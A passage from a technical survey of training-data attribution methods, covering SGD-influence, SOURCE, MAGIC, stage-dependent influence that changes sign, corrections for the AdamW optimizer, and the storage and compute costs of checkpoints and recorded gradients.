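*SGD-influence*, a method from 2019, makes that forecast by following the effect of a skipped example to the end of training. If two runs differ by a small amount δ in their parameters, the next step changes the difference to approximately (I − ηH)δ, where H is the Hessian for that step's batch. An example z used at step t therefore has the following effect on the final logit, apart from a factor for the batch size:

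η_t · (−ℓ′_t(z)) · g_T(x)ᵀ (I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − η_{t+1}H_{t+1}) g_t(z).

In the example, P's initial effect of 2 is multiplied by 1 − 0.5 × 1, which gives the correct answer of 1. The formula uses the test input's gradient from the end of training and the training example's gradient from step t, whereas TracIn takes both from the same point in training. The formula is not strictly a kernel, because swapping x and z changes the result.

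The effects of early training fade faster along directions with higher curvature. With a learning rate of 0.1, a hundred further steps leave almost nothing of an effect along a direction with curvature 4, 8% along one with curvature 0.25, and 90% along one with curvature 0.01. Later training therefore removes most early effects along steep directions, and early training affects the finished network mainly through flat ones. This helps explain why a final influence kernel can sometimes predict the results of retraining well even if the NTK changed a lot early on.

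Following every step takes a lot of storage and computation. *Capturing the temporal dependence of training data influence* reduces the work for each new test input by computing one vector per training example that includes the effects of later steps. Each score is then the inner product of that vector and the test input's gradient. With this method, the researchers found that examples from the early and late stages of training affected the final model most.

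*SOURCE*, which Bae and colleagues introduced in their work on unrolled differentiation, needs far fewer saved states. It divides training into segments and treats the average gradients and curvature as constant within each. An example's effect builds up during a segment according to the k-step formula from the previous section. Each later segment of k steps then shrinks that effect along a direction with curvature h, multiplying it by (1 − ηh)^k.

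| Method | Saved states | What happens to an effect after the step |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | A few checkpoints | It stays the same |
| SGD-influence | Every training step | Each later step changes it |
| SOURCE | Six checkpoints in the experiments | Each later segment changes it |
| Influence functions | The final parameters | Training has reached a minimum, so timing doesn't matter |

SOURCE predicted the results of retraining better than influence functions computed from the final parameters, on tasks including regression, image classification and language modeling. It was also better at choosing training examples whose removal would flip a prediction. Its advantage was clearest for models that had not converged and for models trained in several stages. Influence functions do badly in these cases because they assume the final parameters are optimal for all the data, but training on a second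 dataset may have partly undone what the network learned from the first.

These gains come from using the actual length of training as well as earlier parameters. The influence formula assumes that training ran until the parameters stopped moving. Running SOURCE with the final parameters in every segment would show how much the checkpoints contribute.

A method called MAGIC computes the exact derivative of a prediction with respect to the weight of every training example. It does this by differentiating backward through the whole training run, which takes about as much computation as training the network again. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reports that MAGIC's scores predict the effects of removing training data almost perfectly, provided that the retrained network uses the same random choices as the original.

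Explaining each prediction separately takes one backward pass per prediction. Chen and colleagues reduce the number of passes by differentiating combinations of predictions and estimating each prediction's scores from the results. On ResNet-9 and a language model with 92 million parameters, their method beat the others they tested with the same number of passes. The exact scores from separate passes would be a good reference for testing the final NTK, because they describe one particular network and involve no noise from retraining.

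### Influence that peaks or changes sign

Training on one example can lower the loss on another at one stage of learning and raise it at the next. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, showed this in a two-layer linear network that learns the features of animals and plants. The network first learns to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally dogs from cats. While it is learning the first distinction, training on "dog" lowers the loss on "sparrow", because both are animals. When it starts to separate mammals from birds, training on "dog" raises that loss. The size of the influence peaks as the network learns each new distinction.

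One study measured influence at each checkpoint by sampling many nearby parameter values and checking whether the losses on two examples rose and fell together, which avoids inverting a Hessian. Retraining without "dog" and comparing the losses throughout training gave a similar pattern, including the changes of sign. In another test, leaving out examples for only a short period changed the losses most when that period coincided with the measured peak in influence.

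The same thing happens in language models, though the evidence is less direct. Very early in the training of the Pythia models, training on opening brackets and similar marks helped the models predict closing ones, and vice versa, but this soon reversed as the models learned to tell them apart. Words that repeat an earlier pattern in the text influenced each other more strongly for about 30,000 steps, then less. In a small model trained from scratch, giving such patterns extra weight sped up learning to continue them much more when done just as that learning began than when done earlier.

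If a training example's kernel value changes sign during training, using only the final kernel can give its contribution the wrong sign. Suppose an image has a loss derivative factor −ℓ′ of 0.5 and a kernel value of 2 early in training, and later a factor of 0.1 and a kernel value of −3. Its contribution to the logit is 0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × (−3) = 0.7. Multiplying its tracked weight, 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, by the final kernel value gives −1.8, which wrongly implies that the image lowered the logit.

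TracIn with a checkpoint from each period would give the correct total of 0.7. But as Lee and colleagues point out, opposite effects can cancel in any method that sums over training. An image that contributed 5 early and −5 later would get a score of zero, despite its large effect at both stages. That score is correct for dividing up the final logit, but explaining how the network learned to recognize the test image would require a separate score for each stage.

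The experiments don't show how common sign changes are in image classifiers. The linear network was built to learn a hierarchy in stages, and the researchers measured influence on the loss instead of measuring the NTK. A classifier with two easily separated classes may go through few such stages.

### Methods that assume the wrong optimizer

Saving the whole training history doesn't help if the formula describes a different optimizer from the one that trained the network. TracIn and SGD-influence assume plain gradient descent, while most modern models use AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. Adam divides each parameter's step by the typical size of that parameter's recent gradients. If we ignore momentum and the effect of an example on these typical sizes, one step on z changes the logit of x in proportion to

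−ℓ′(z) · g(x)ᵀDg(z),

where D is a diagonal matrix with one divided by the typical gradient size of each parameter. This is the NTK with D as the matrix M from the general formula.

The difference can reverse a ranking. In the earlier example with three parameters, the NTK gave images A, B and C scores of 3, 1 and 2. If the typical gradient sizes of the three parameters are 3, 0.25 and 1, their scores under Adam are 1, 4 and 2.

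Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, derived a version of SGD-influence for AdamW that includes momentum and changes in typical gradient sizes. To test it, they removed one example from one training step, reran the rest of training, and measured the change in the loss on a validation example. The table gives the rank correlation between the predicted and measured changes for models trained with AdamW.

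| Model and data | Learning rate | Formula for plain gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Convolutional network, handwritten digits | 0.0001 | 0.122 | 0.511 |
| Convolutional network, handwritten digits | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 0.000002 | 0.197 | 0.342 |

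The AdamW formula was better in every case. For the digit network at a learning rate of 0.0001, correcting for the optimizer more than quadrupled the correlation but closed less than half of the gap to a perfect correlation. At 0.001, both formulas were close to useless.

Most of the remaining error comes from assuming that a small change in the parameters affects later steps linearly. The error in each step grows with the learning rate and accumulates until the end of training. For the digit networks, the AdamW formula ranked the examples within each batch almost perfectly near the end of the run at all three learning rates. It was least accurate for examples from early in training, where the final NTK is also most likely to be wrong. One reason may be that differences in batch order alone can send copies of the same network to separate regions of low loss during the first few epochs, as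 Fort and colleagues found with ResNet20. A linear formula can't describe such a jump.

This seems to conflict with MAGIC's near-perfect predictions, which also rely on a linear approximation. But Chen and colleagues assume training is smooth enough that small changes in the data have controlled effects, while Deng and colleagues tested ordinary learning rates and also approximated the Hessian. Running both methods on the same networks would show which difference matters.

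A separate experiment on data selection supports the claim that errors accumulate. Deng and colleagues chose training examples for a digit network by predicting their effect some number of training steps ahead. Of the four distances they tried, the best was 5 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 steps at 0.001 and 25 steps at 0.0001. Predicting further ahead than that made the selection worse, even though it covered more of the training process.

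These results also bear on the text experiments of Tsai and colleagues, who trained their classifiers with Adam but computed tracked weights, TracIn scores and NTKs as if they had used plain gradient descent. A kernel that included D might have done better. We can't estimate by how much, because Deng and colleagues tested a different method and measured single removals instead of large deletions. Their image results don't resolve this either, since the right kernel may depend on the optimizer.

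### What checkpoints cost

The table compares the resources needed for one checkpoint and for seven, assuming four bytes per number and 12,000 training examples. The last row applies if you want to reuse the gradients, each compressed to 512 numbers.

| | One checkpoint | Seven checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters of the digit classifier | 0.4 MB | 2.7 MB |
| Parameters of a model with a billion parameters | 4 GB | 28 GB |
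| Training gradients to compute | 12,000 | 84,000 |
| Compressed gradients to store | 25 MB | 172 MB |

Each test input also needs seven gradients instead of one. By comparison, SGD-influence needs the parameters from every training step, which would take up 4 TB for a model with a billion parameters trained for 1,000 steps.

If only a few checkpoints can be used, they probably shouldn't be spaced evenly. The exact sum weights the kernel at each training step by the loss derivatives at that step, so most checkpoints should come from the period when those derivatives are large and the kernel is changing. A checkpoint of the untrained network should represent only the first few steps, not a seventh of the run, as it would with seven evenly spaced checkpoints.

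*Traceprop* avoids separate gradient computations by recording gradients while the network trains. The gradient for one layer is the product of the activations entering the layer and the derivatives of the output. Ordinary training computes both for every example and then discards them. *Traceprop* multiplies each by a small random matrix and stores the much smaller product. It also collects the two K-FAC matrices for each layer, so it can later apply an approximate inverse Hessian without another pass over the data.

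Recording gradients added 2.6% to the fine-tuning time of a language model with a billion parameters, compared with 10.7% for the best single-pass setting of LogIX, an existing tool. For a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the increases were 11.3% and 27.0%. The fine-tuning trained only small matrices added to the model, and *Traceprop* recorded gradients only for those. Recording every parameter's gradient during full training would take more work.

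A test input may arrive after training, so its gradient has to be computed at the final parameters. The score is the inner product of that gradient with the sum of the training example's gradients, each stored at the step where it was computed. This is SGD-influence without the matrices that carry each gradient's effect through later steps. The stored gradients also don't include Adam's rescaling, so storing them doesn't by itself correct for the optimizer.

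On a small transformer, *Traceprop* reached an LDS of 0.641 and LogIX reached 0.639. Both scores were computed with gradients from the finished model, so they measure how well the compression and the approximate inverse Hessian work, not the benefit of recording gradients during training.

One smaller experiment does test the effect of recording gradients during training. It fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,000 movie reviews and used 500 retraining subsets to compare the recorded gradients with gradients computed at the final checkpoint of the same run.

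| Gradients | Plain inner product, LDS | TRAK's formula, LDS |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded during training | 0.087 ± 0.049 | 0.174 ± 0.066 |
| Final checkpoint | 0.031 ± 0.067 | 0.097 ± 0.051 |

The recorded gradients had the higher average with both formulas, but the differences are about as large as the standard deviations, and *Traceprop* doesn't claim an advantage. Even a clear advantage wouldn't show that the kernel had changed. The recorded gradients include the loss derivatives from earlier in training, when they were larger, so better weights alone could raise the score. The test proposed earlier, which gives the final kernel the same total weights, would distinguish the effect of better weights from that of a changing kernel.
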